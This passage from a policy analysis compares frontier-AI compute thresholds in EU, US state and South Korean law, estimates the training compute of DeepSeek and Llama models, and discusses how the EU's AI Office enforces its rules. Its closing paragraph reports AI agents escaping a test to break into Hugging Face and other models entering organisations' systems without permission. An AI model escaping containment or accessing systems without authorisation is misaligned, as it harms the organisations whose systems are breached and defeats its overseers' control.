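| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Over $500 million a year for the full duties | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | In force since January 2026 |
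| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 | Same as California | Same as California | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Same as California | Framework and a yearly independent audit | In force from January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act and decree | 10^26 or more, plus other criteria | None | Risk management plan and user protection | In force since January 2026 |

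President Biden's executive order came first. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but state legislators kept its number.

California's law has two tiers. According to the copy in the AGORA archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short transparency report at each launch and report critical safety incidents. A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Legislators wrote in their findings that they kept the scope narrow to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and they accepted that those companies' models might one day need another law.

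New York passed its law in 2025 and amended it in March 2026. The amended version includes the 10^26 threshold and the $500 million condition (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the annual audit as the significant addition to what the other two states require.

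South Korea set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP in the decree that implements the AI Basic Act. The government published a draft in November 2025, and Yoo reported the next month that it would finalise the text largely unchanged (*South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, 2025). To come under the Korean rules, a model that passes 10^26 must also meet other criteria, including that it represents state-of-the-art technology, according to ZwillGen's *A Window Into South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. Just before the law took effect, Yoo (2026) reported that the government had also promised at least a year without investigations or fines.

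None of these laws uses 10^25, but they come from only some of the world's legislatures, and a bill elsewhere may well use it. Norway would adopt the figure along with the rest of the Act, but it would do so under its existing treaty with the EU.

### Who copied whom

New York amended its frontier AI law by copying parts of California's. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original law covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The amendment replaced these spending thresholds with California's revenue test and adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk. The bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January begins with a finding that "New York is leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research", and California's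 begins with the same sentence, with only the state's name changed.

In his signing statement, Governor Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* calls the Californian law a model for the Illinois one.

The states took their number from Biden's order, which is older than any of their laws. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out that the Illinois threshold mirrors the one in the order. The wording also supports this, since the order and all three state laws count "integer or floating-point operations", whereas the Act counts only floating-point operations. Biden signed the order in October 2023, almost seven months before the Council gave the Act its final approval.

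South Korea is better evidence about the EU's influence, because its officials chose the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP while knowing that the EU's was 10^25. In the *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Ministry of Science and ICT attributed its choice to advances in AI technology and to regulatory trends abroad, "such as the U.S. 10 to the 26th power standard". A note in the same document lists the EU's 10^25 next to California's 10^26. The ministry had plainly studied the EU's AI Act, since it also cited that Act's exclusion of national security as a parallel for its own.

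South Korea may have chosen the higher threshold to limit regulation rather than to follow Washington. The ministry wrote that it wanted to promote the industry and impose only the minimum necessary requirements, and a higher threshold does that. In September 2025, The Asia Business Daily reported that no model in the world yet met the draft's 10^26 standard, though the government expected some soon. That claim is hard to check because developers rarely publish their training compute, but public estimates from mid-2025 put about 30 models over 10^25. South Korea would therefore have regulated a few dozen models from the first day if it had used the EU's number, whereas it expected to start with none or very few under the American one.

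Bradford's theory that companies will lobby at home for the European rule fits these cases poorly. OpenAI asked Newsom to align California's rules with the Code, but the law he signed uses the threshold from a revoked US executive order instead of the EU's 10^25.

### Duties that resemble the Code's

The duties appear to have spread further than the number. A large developer in California must explain in its framework how it sets capability thresholds, reduces risks, secures unreleased weights, uses outside evaluators and responds to incidents. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish summaries of its risk assessments by the time it launches a model. Signatories of the Code do all of this in some form.

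The state laws differ from the Code in their details. In California, a developer has to publish the framework itself, not just a summary, though it can redact trade secrets and sensitive security details. The deadlines for reporting incidents also differ. California allows 15 days, New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, and all three require a report within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

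The timing allows for European influence on California's SB 53. The final Code came out in July 2025, and the Assembly's amendments of 5 September put the duty to publish safety frameworks in its final form (California Legislature, 2025). But legislators attributed the idea to industry. They wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks as an industry best practice, and that the law was necessary because not all developers reported consistently. New York's legislators repeated the finding almost word for word, and neither text mentions the EU.

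SB 53's vocabulary also suggests that its duties came from the developers. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the amendments recast the earlier drafts' "safety and security protocols" as "frontier AI frameworks", which is close to the name that companies use for their own policies. The Code's drafters had built on the same policies, so its similarity to SB 53 is weak evidence of a Brussels effect on the duties, though California's drafters may have taken details from the Code.

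South Korea's duties are looser. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) lists a risk management plan, measures to protect users over the system's life cycle, and reporting. Still, 최, 송 and colleagues translated and explained the Code for Korean readers in *유럽연합 인공지능법 범용인공지능모델 실천강령 안내서*, on behalf of the country's AI Safety Institute. They describe their guide as reference material for information and research and disclaim any official position, so it shows only that Korean specialists find the Code worth studying.

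### Whether the states accept documents written for the EU

A state could give European rules some legal effect without copying them, by accepting compliance with them as compliance with its own law. None of the three state laws does this. California and New York will let a developer follow a federal rule in place of the state's own, but only for incident reporting and only if the federal rule is at least about as strict. The "Interoperability" section in the Senate's version of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, goes further. It would let a developer follow a federal rule in place of the whole act if that rule also requires independent audits, but it too applies only to federal rules.

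A developer can still use one document for both the Code and California's law, as OpenAI does with its single framework. California accepts a transparency report that is part of a larger document, such as a system card. It also asks large developers to describe how they incorporate international standards and industry best practice, and a developer could cite the Code there. But meeting the EU's requirements does not legally count toward compliance in California, and if the two sets of requirements diverge, the developer must meet both.

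In February 2026 Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). This bill is separate from the law that the governor signed in July. It would protect a developer from liability if its model contributed to a disaster, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. To qualify, the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and it must have published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

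Under the bill text from the Illinois General Assembly, a developer that has produced a substantially similar safety protocol would count as compliant if it agreed to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's Act, which in practice means the Code. Signing the voluntary Code would then have given the developer a defence in an Illinois court. This is the most direct legislative use of the Code in any of these American texts, and it would have made signing more valuable to companies that had little interest in pleasing the AI Office.

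Even so, this is modest evidence, because an agreement to let a federal agency evaluate the developer's models would have served equally well, and some large developers already cooperate with the government in that way. The bill also kept the American number, defining a frontier model as one above 10^26 operations or, alternatively, above $100 million in computing costs. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, $100 million pays for about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. So Cunningham was prepared to accept the Code's duties but set a threshold several times higher than the one that triggers them in Europe.

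### The tenfold gap and Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, shows what the gap means for a real model. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. By the Commission's formula:

C ≈ 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This agrees with the Austrian regulator's estimate and is 38% of the American threshold. The EU presumes that the model is a systemic-risk model, though Meta has until August 2027 to comply. The model is below the threshold in California, New York, Illinois and South Korea. Meta's revenue is hundreds of times the $500 million in the state laws, but the revenue test applies only to developers with a model above 10^26 FLOP.

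A model with 405 billion parameters crosses the EU's line after about 4.1 trillion tokens of training and the American line after about 41 trillion. To bring Llama 3.1 405B under California's law, Meta would have to train it with another 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than one and a half times the compute its original training used.

### Why the same number could still catch different models

Suppose California lowered its threshold to 10^25 tomorrow. The two laws would still not cover the same companies, because they count differently.

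California's definition mentions fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications", but not the production of non-public synthetic data, which the European Commission also counts. If a developer used 9 × 10^24 FLOP on training and another 2 × 10^24 on synthetic data, its total would be 1.1 × 10^25 under the Commission's rules and 9 × 10^24 under the wording of SB 53.

The laws also differ on companies that modify someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company generally becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If a second company fine-tunes the 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP model from earlier sections with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, it exceeds that third and takes on systemic-risk duties in the EU. California defines a frontier developer by how much compute that person "has used, or intends to use"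 on the model. The second company used only 5 × 10^24 FLOP itself, so on the natural reading it would not be covered even if California's threshold were 10^25.

Distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, is another example. New York's original law covered distilled models if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. The amended law dropped this rule when it adopted California's definitions. Until then, New York's rule was in one respect stricter than the EU's, which doesn't count the parent model's compute.

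Revenue matters most for start-ups. If a company has $200 million in revenue and trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the model exceeds every compute threshold in the table. The company must meet the full duties in Europe, but California does not require it to write a framework because its revenue is too low.

### Why the newest models reveal little

After the Illinois bill passed, Crowell & Moring wrote that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 FLOP, and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If the projections are right, the American threshold will cover about as many models in 2027 as the EU's covered in mid-2025. The number above 10^25 must have grown since then, because every model that crosses 10^26 also crosses 10^25, and smaller developers are still reaching the lower threshold.

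The handful at the top attract most of the attention, and they say least about which number developers use. A company would test a model of 2 × 10^26 FLOP before selling it in Texas whether it followed the EU's threshold or California's. **Only models between 10^25 and 10^26 can show whether the EU's number governs anything outside the EU.**

The table sets out what each explanation predicts for a model that its developer sells only outside Europe.

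| Training compute | Developer applies 10^25 everywhere | Developer applies 10^26 outside the EU | Developer goes by capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^24 | No full evaluation | No full evaluation | Depends on the model |
| 3 × 10^25 | Full evaluation | No full evaluation | Depends on the model |
| 2 × 10^26 | Full evaluation | Full evaluation | Depends on the model, but probably yes |

The condition that the developer does not sell in Europe is awkward but necessary. If it also sold the 3 × 10^25 FLOP model there, the Act would require the evaluation, so carrying it out would not show that the developer had made 10^25 its own rule. A looser test works for models sold everywhere, using measures that a company can confine to one region, such as monitoring and filters. If developers extended these measures to American users for models just above 10^25 but not for models just below it,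 the threshold would be having some effect on how they treat those users.

The last column is the harder problem. A model with more compute is usually more capable, so a developer that ignores FLOP will still tend to test the 3 × 10^25 model more thoroughly than the smaller one. Isolating the threshold's effect would require a pair of models with similar abilities on either side of 10^25 that their developer treated differently. The large developers' own policies use capability triggers, so there is no strong reason to expect many such pairs. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which covers models between the two lines because of EU law, is the closest thing to a positive result so far, but it only shows what the company has committed to on paper.

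The thresholds may change. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It must consider thresholds in "international standards", but the law requires it to align only with a federal definition, and it is debatable whether an EU regulation counts as an international standard. The Commission can also raise the EU's threshold. If it chose 10^26, the EU would share a number with the four other jurisdictions and with Biden's executive order, where that number came from.

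## Chinese developers and open-weight models

Chinese companies are the largest group of leading developers that haven't signed the Code. Many of them release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The 10^25 FLOP line may not constrain such a model, because its training may have used less compute than that or its developer may have no office or assets in the EU that a regulator could act against. Taking the model off the market also doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded.

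### How much compute the models took

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company founded in 2023, publishes enough about its main models for outsiders to estimate their training compute. They are "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters to process each token, or piece of text. According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger version, V4-Pro, has layers with 384 small networks, called experts. For each token, a layer uses six selected experts and one that is always active. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token.

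The P in the European Commission's formula should therefore count only the active parameters, since the others aren't used to process that token. Using the total parameter count would put the estimate for V4-Pro at about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, more than thirty times too high.

For the older DeepSeek-V3, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 37 billion active parameters, and the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) gives 14.8 trillion training tokens:

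C ≈ 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the line. The other method, counting chip-hours, gives a similar answer. The survey reports 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, which would come to 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP if each chip did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as in the earlier example.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute before post-training | Share of the line |
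|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% |

It is unclear whether V4-Pro crosses the 10^25 FLOP line. Its main training run ended about 3 × 10^23 FLOP short, a gap equal to about another trillion tokens of training. DeepSeek then trained separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields, and distilled them into a single model. Fine-tuning counts towards the total, but DeepSeek could argue that the specialists were "parent" models, whose training the Commission excludes from the total.

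The formula is also approximate. It omits some of the computation that relates distant parts of a long text, and V4-Pro trained on some very long texts. The Commission accepts an error of 30%, ten times the gap between the estimate and the line. DeepSeek probably did not size the run to avoid the Act, because a developer trying to do so would have left more room below the line for post-training.

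For some other models, the active parameter count can at least be used to estimate how much training would take them over the line. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, lists 40 billion active parameters, so the model would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 42 trillion training tokens, more than V4-Pro's 33 trillion. Estimates for Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen models or Xiaomi's MiMo would also need both the active parameter count and the number of training tokens, and a total parameter count can't replace either.

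Newer models may fall further below the line even as they improve. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), published in September, lists "8B/16B" active parameters for a model that matched V4-Pro before post-training in DeepSeek's own tests. Even with 16B active parameters, it would need about 104 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP.

Ranking models by training compute can also put a weaker model above a stronger one. In DeepSeek's tests, the base version of V3 beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks, though Llama's training took more than eleven times as much compute. The Act's presumption of systemic risk covers Llama but not DeepSeek-V3.

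### The proposal to move the line after DeepSeek

European officials noticed this problem soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* reported that year that DeepSeek's success had led the European Commission to discuss updating the threshold. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said that many models had probably exceeded the threshold and that DeepSeek had shown developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. He said the threshold should change over time and be supplemented by benchmarks and other indicators of capability.

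His two observations support opposite changes. The Commission should raise the threshold if too many models exceed it, but lower it if capable models fall below it. Raising it would also fit the EU's wish to reduce regulatory burdens, as Pinsent Masons noted.

A lower line would be a poor guide to capability. If the Commission had set it at 3 × 10^24 FLOP to cover DeepSeek-V3, the line would also have covered the 70-billion-parameter Llama model from the earlier example, which took 6.3 × 10^24, even though DeepSeek-V3 outperformed a much larger version of that model on most benchmarks. The line would still have missed V4-Flash, which took less compute than V3 but, according to DeepSeek, beats a later version of V3 on most benchmarks.

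Designating individual models avoids this difficulty. Pinsent Masons thought it "highly likely" that the Commission would consider designating a mainstream app like DeepSeek, whatever its compute. V4-Pro would be a plausible candidate. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities requires a model to match the most advanced models. DeepSeek could reply that V4-Pro does not, since the company estimated that the model's reasoning trailed the best models by three to six months. The Commission could still rely on other criteria, such as the number of registered users.

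A Chinese company's engineering led the EU to question its 10^25 FLOP threshold, though the discussion has not changed the law. This foreign influence on Brussels fits Crum's account of regulators learning from experience better than Bradford's account of EU standards spreading abroad.

### What open-weight developers are excused from

Article 54(6) exempts developers of open-source models from appointing a representative in the EU. They are also exempt from the two documentation duties. Neither exemption applies if the model is classified as having systemic risk.

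| Duty | Open-source model outside the systemic-risk class | Closed model outside the class | Any systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities and for companies building on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the developer is from outside the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy and public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk evaluation, mitigation, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

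To qualify for this relief, a developer that makes its weights downloadable must also license people to use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish information about the model's architecture and use. Llama 4's terms, which withheld rights from people in the EU, would probably not qualify.

**The 10^25 FLOP line therefore matters more for an open-weight developer than for a closed one.** If V4-Pro's final count is 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and its licence qualifies, DeepSeek needs only a copyright policy and a training-data summary. At 1.01 × 10^25, it must meet every obligation in the last column unless it persuades the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk. The 2% difference in compute would have no noticeable effect on what the model can do.

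*DeepSeek*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reported that some officials worried DeepSeek's success could start a race to the bottom, in which companies neglect basic safeguards to release similar small models as fast as possible. A developer that keeps a model under the line avoids the Act's testing duties unless the Commission designates the model, so the law does little to discourage such a race.

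### A developer with no European office

If V4-Pro is over the 10^25 FLOP line, DeepSeek must meet all the systemic-risk duties and have a representative in the EU. The EU may not be able to make it comply.

The closest precedent comes from data protection law, where Christakis and Raj (2026), in *DeepSeek One Year Later*, traced how regulators responded to DeepSeek's chatbot. Italy's data protection authority wrote to the company on 28 January 2025. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The authority found that Italians could still use the website, and on 30 January it banned DeepSeek from processing their data. DeepSeek did not name a representative under the GDPR until late May 2025, and the ban was still in force a year after it was imposed.

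South Korea's privacy regulator had more success. It secured changes from DeepSeek, and the service resumed within ten weeks. Christakis and Raj attribute the difference partly to the regulator's record of tough enforcement, which made the consequences of refusal credible, and partly to market incentives. They call DeepSeek's conduct "selective engagement". So the company does comply with foreign rules in some cases, but market size alone does not determine when.

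Losing much of the European market also did little to stop DeepSeek's growth. Its downloads rose by 960% in the nine months after R1 came out. Christakis and Raj cite Microsoft research that put DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 43% in Russia and between 11% and 18% in parts of Africa. They conclude that the episode casts doubt on the Brussels effect's assumption that access to rich markets gives regulators enough leverage. Bradford's first condition fails for DeepSeek, at least, because the company can do without Europe.

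However, the evidence concerns one young company and a different law. The EU can act more easily against ByteDance, whose TikTok has a large European business, and Alibaba, which sells cloud services to European companies. It can also put pressure on intermediaries with assets in Europe. Berlin's data protection authority tried this by sending Apple and Google notices about the DeepSeek app in their app stores, though Christakis and Raj see risks as well as promise in the approach.

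### Weights that people have already downloaded

App store restrictions and bans can limit access to a service, but they cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded. DeepSeek has put the V4 weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and anyone who has downloaded them can run the model without further contact with the company.

*DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes an example from September, in which V4-Flash ran on a single server with four AMD accelerator cards and 1 TiB of memory. The server produced about 1,300 tokens a second while handling 64 requests at once. Most of the model's 284 billion parameters are stored in four bits each, so the weights take up roughly 150 GB and would fit on a portable hard drive. If the Commission ordered DeepSeek to withdraw V4-Flash, this server could still run it.

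Of the Act's duties, testing before release spreads especially well beyond Europe when a model is released openly, because everyone gets the same file. DeepSeek could not easily release the file elsewhere a month before Europe, since Europeans could download it from the same page.

The duties that continue after release are much less effective for open-weight models. DeepSeek cannot monitor someone else's server or add a filter to it, and users can remove safeguards by further training. Protecting the weights against theft has very little purpose once they are public. The Code's last resort, withdrawing the model, stops only new downloads from the developer's own page. Nearly all the benefit of the systemic-risk duties for these models therefore depends on what the developer does before release.

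Some duties can still fall on whoever adapts the weights. Microsoft modified DeepSeek's R1 to make MAI-DS-R1 and has published a training-data summary for it. Under the Commission's one-third rule, a company would need to use about 10^24 FLOP modifying a model of R1's size to become a new provider, so few businesses that adapt Chinese models will take on the developer's duties.

### What Chinese companies have done

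No Chinese developer is on the Commission's list of the Code's signatories, and none appears to have announced a representative under the Act. Neither fact proves a breach, since signing the Code is voluntary and a company may not need a representative. Article 54, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires a company that appoints one to give the mandate to the AI Office on request, but does not require the company to publish it. Developers also send notifications of systemic-risk models to the Commission, so outsiders cannot rule out that DeepSeek has notified it about V4-Pro.

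Training-data summaries are easier to check because Article 53 requires developers to publish them. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin searches for and grades these summaries. As of 7 August 2026, five days after the Commission's enforcement powers began, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) listed only one Chinese developer with a summary, MiniMax.

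By a later count in AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, the number of summaries had risen from 39 to 80, including eight from four Chinese companies: MiniMax, Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. DeepSeek-V4 received a D+ for both transparency and usefulness, near the bottom of the table. But Tencent's Hy3 and MiniMax's M3 each got a C+ and a C, slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The tracker had no entry for Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu or Xiaomi, even among the models it counted as missing a summary.

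Pressure from the AI Office may explain some of the increase. In late August it sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set went to companies that had neither published summaries nor taken part in informal talks on compliance. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to a dpa report carried by Rhein-Zeitung (2026). But AIAL complains that summaries are very hard to find, so its later count may include some that were already online in August.

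Virkkunen did not name the Chinese companies in that report. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, she said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety, and about twenty on copyright and training data. If any of the ten is Chinese, the AI Office probably regards its models as candidates for the systemic-risk duties. Questions about copyright would not be evidence of that.

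At least four Chinese companies have now produced these summaries, which European law requires. That is fair evidence that the law reaches Chinese developers, but not that the 10^25 line has spread to China, because the duty to publish a summary also applies to models below the line. It is also one of the least demanding duties in the Act, and a company can fulfil it without testing or changing its model.

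### Why they might stay away

The Chinese legal commentator Zhang Ying offered an explanation in *欧盟的“有条件需要”* ("The EU's 'Conditional Need'", August 2026), which describes Chinese developers as caught between two governments. In Zhang's account, developers that keep their distance from European codes face case-by-case scrutiny and higher compliance costs, and have no say in how the rules develop. If they sign and promote their open weights in Europe, they may prompt Beijing to restrict the export of those weights, which it increasingly sees as a strategic asset.

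Zhang gave the example of a Chinese company that puts a trained model on a cloud server in Europe for customers there. The company might need a Chinese export licence for the technology and a security assessment for any data that leaves China.

Zhang's commentary is only indirect evidence because it concerns the code on labelling AI-generated content, not the General-Purpose AI Code. The only Chinese-owned signatory it mentions is the computer maker Lenovo. Its argument may also apply to the General-Purpose AI Code, but Zhang did not make that case or report any developer's own account of its reasons.

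It also wrongly equates 10^25 FLOP with about 70 billion parameters. A dense model of that size reaches the line only after training on about 24 trillion tokens. V4-Pro has more than twenty times as many parameters in total, and its main training run still ended just short of the line. A Chinese developer that relied on Zhang's figure could mistakenly conclude that it owed the full systemic-risk duties.

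The fear of export limits is plausible, but signing a code would not by itself send any weights abroad, and DeepSeek had already published its weights worldwide without signing. A Chinese company has more reason to worry about the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code than about the labelling code, because a signatory to the chapter has to send the AI Office an unredacted safety framework and detailed reports on its models. Beijing might object to a foreign government receiving those documents.

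There are also less dramatic explanations. DeepSeek is a young company that faced about a dozen regulators at once, and Christakis and Raj acknowledge that it may simply have put its limited resources where they mattered most. A developer that believes its models are below the line also gains little from the Safety and Security chapter.

### What triggers duties in China

Chinese developers must also follow rules at home, which depend on the type of service offered. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For EU Businesses Using China-Based AI Services* lists separate regulations for generative AI services, "deep synthesis" (software that generates or alters media) and recommendation algorithms. Most of the duties fall on the companies that provide these services. Using more compute to train a chatbot's model does not move the chatbot into a different category.

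The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold therefore has no obvious place in those regulations. A rule based on what a service does can cover small models as readily as large ones, so it is better suited to controlling content than to singling out the few models that might help someone build a weapon.

China and the EU both have labelling rules for AI-generated content. Since 1 September 2025, people in China who publish such content online have had to declare and label it. The EU's rules, under Article 50, began to apply eleven months later. If a Chinese company labels its output in both places, it probably didn't start because of European law.

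### Europe's bargaining power

Demand for Chinese models in Europe grew in the summer of 2026. In June the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's frontier models, and Claude Fable 5 briefly went offline worldwide. The administration later lifted the controls, but Zhang, citing the *Financial Times*, writes that the episode deeply affected European companies, which saw that a foreign supplier could cut them off overnight. President Macron raised the same danger in front of President Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit that month.

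Low prices also attract companies to Chinese models. Zhang reports that Floxy, an Estonian company, cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to DeepSeek-V3. Siemens has expanded its work with Alibaba Cloud and is building Qwen models into its industrial software.

This gives Chinese developers more to lose in Europe than DeepSeek had in January 2025, so they have a better reason to comply. It also means the EU would lose more by excluding them. Christakis and Raj observe that keeping DeepSeek out may only deepen Europe's dependence on American companies. Virkkunen wants Europe to develop its own models so that it depends on neither country. Until it has competitive ones, banning a popular Chinese model would hurt European businesses as well as the model's developer.

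The EU's leverage from this demand depends on how Europeans use the models. If Siemens pays Alibaba for a hosted service, Alibaba has revenue to protect and a contract that the EU can disrupt. If Floxy downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on its own machines, DeepSeek may earn nothing from it and would lose nothing directly if the EU banned DeepSeek's services. Running the model locally also protects a European business from a foreign shutdown, so the users with the strongest reason to choose Chinese open weights give the EU the least leverage over their developers.

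Beijing could change this by restricting the export of weights. Europeans who wanted the newest Chinese models would then have to buy them as hosted services, and the Chinese developers would have European revenue at stake. The EU would gain leverage over future models, but its businesses would again depend on suppliers that a foreign government could cut off.

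## Enforcement by the AI Office and pressure from the US government

In Bradford's theory, the Brussels Effect depends on a regulator that can enforce its rules, because a company that expects no penalty has little reason to comply in Europe, let alone elsewhere. The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. In the first three months it used only the mildest of them, asking companies for information. In early November Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen still described formal investigations as a possible next step.

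### The steps open to the Commission

The AI Office usually begins with informal talks. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, these "technical compliance dialogues" are still its preferred tool, and it may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough.

| Formal step | What it allows | Likely effect outside the EU |
|---|---|---|
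| Information request (Article 91) | The Commission demands documents and answers | None directly |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Its staff or independent experts test the model | The developer may fix any fault they find for all its customers |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | The Commission requires new safeguards, or restricts, withdraws or recalls the model | Safeguards may spread, but a withdrawal covers only the EU market |
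| Fine (Article 101) | The company pays up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Sales outside the EU raise the maximum |

A separate regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out how evaluations and fining proceedings work. The law firm CMS noted that the draft let the Commission demand access to a model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. Before the Commission imposes a fine, the company can see the file and reply in writing to the preliminary findings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A fine is therefore likely to take much longer than a request for information.

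Suppose a company has a worldwide turnover of €50 billion:

3% × €50 billion = €1.5 billion

The AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose AI models at 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €50 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with less than €500 million in turnover. A start-up with €20 million in sales could in theory be fined three quarters of a year's revenue.

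If the larger company earned 15% of its turnover in the EU, the maximum fine would equal a fifth of its annual EU sales. Leaving the EU would cost it all €7.5 billion of those sales every year, so the threat of one fine should not make it leave. It also could not reduce the maximum much by selling less in the EU, since the calculation uses worldwide turnover. But the Commission can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach, and the maximum is a poor guide to what it would charge for a first offence.

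### The first requests, in August 2026

Accounts of the first requests differ on when the AI Office sent them, how many companies received them and whether those companies had to answer.

Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, dates them to 24 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Virkkunen had confirmed the requests by 26 August, when Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. The later date may come from her LinkedIn post the following weekend.

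Mondaq and Euractiv also write that more than 30 companies received the questions on copyright, but the Commission gives this number as the total for safety and copyright together. A spokesman told MLex on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and training. The Commission repeated the total on 1 September, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). The total also fits Virkkunen's later breakdown of about ten companies for safety and about twenty for copyright.

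Companies had to answer the documents, even though they were titled "Simple request for information". For general-purpose models, the text of Article 101 published by the European Commission allows fines for failing to comply with an information request or for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Virkkunen had also said in advance that requests would become mandatory in August. Mondaq describes a "simple" request that companies may ignore, but that type falls under the Act's rules on AI systems, not those on general-purpose models. Euractiv expects the Commission to send a second request before it fines any company for not answering.

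The safety questions covered several of the duties in Article 55. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor a model after release. The other set of questions was about how companies comply with EU copyright law.

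Mätzler reports that only providers of systemic-risk models received the additional questions on Article 55. **The Act's systemic-risk class, which the 10^25 line helps define, now affects what the regulator asks a company.** A company outside the class might still have to explain its training data, but not how it tests for biological-weapons risk. A company that received no request may still be in the class, because the Commission skipped some developers it was already in close contact with.

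Virkkunen told TVN24 that the Commission's requests came with guidance on how outside evaluations should work. The guidance could have more effect abroad than the questions, because a written answer to the AI Office may change nothing outside Brussels. If a developer gives independent testers more time or deeper access before a launch, the testers examine the same model that customers in Texas will use.

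### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, more than 700 autonomous agents running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had entered three organisations' systems without permission, also during tests. Both companies had signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter, and their duties under the Act had applied for almost a year. The rules did not prevent the incidents, but that does not prove that either company broke the rules.

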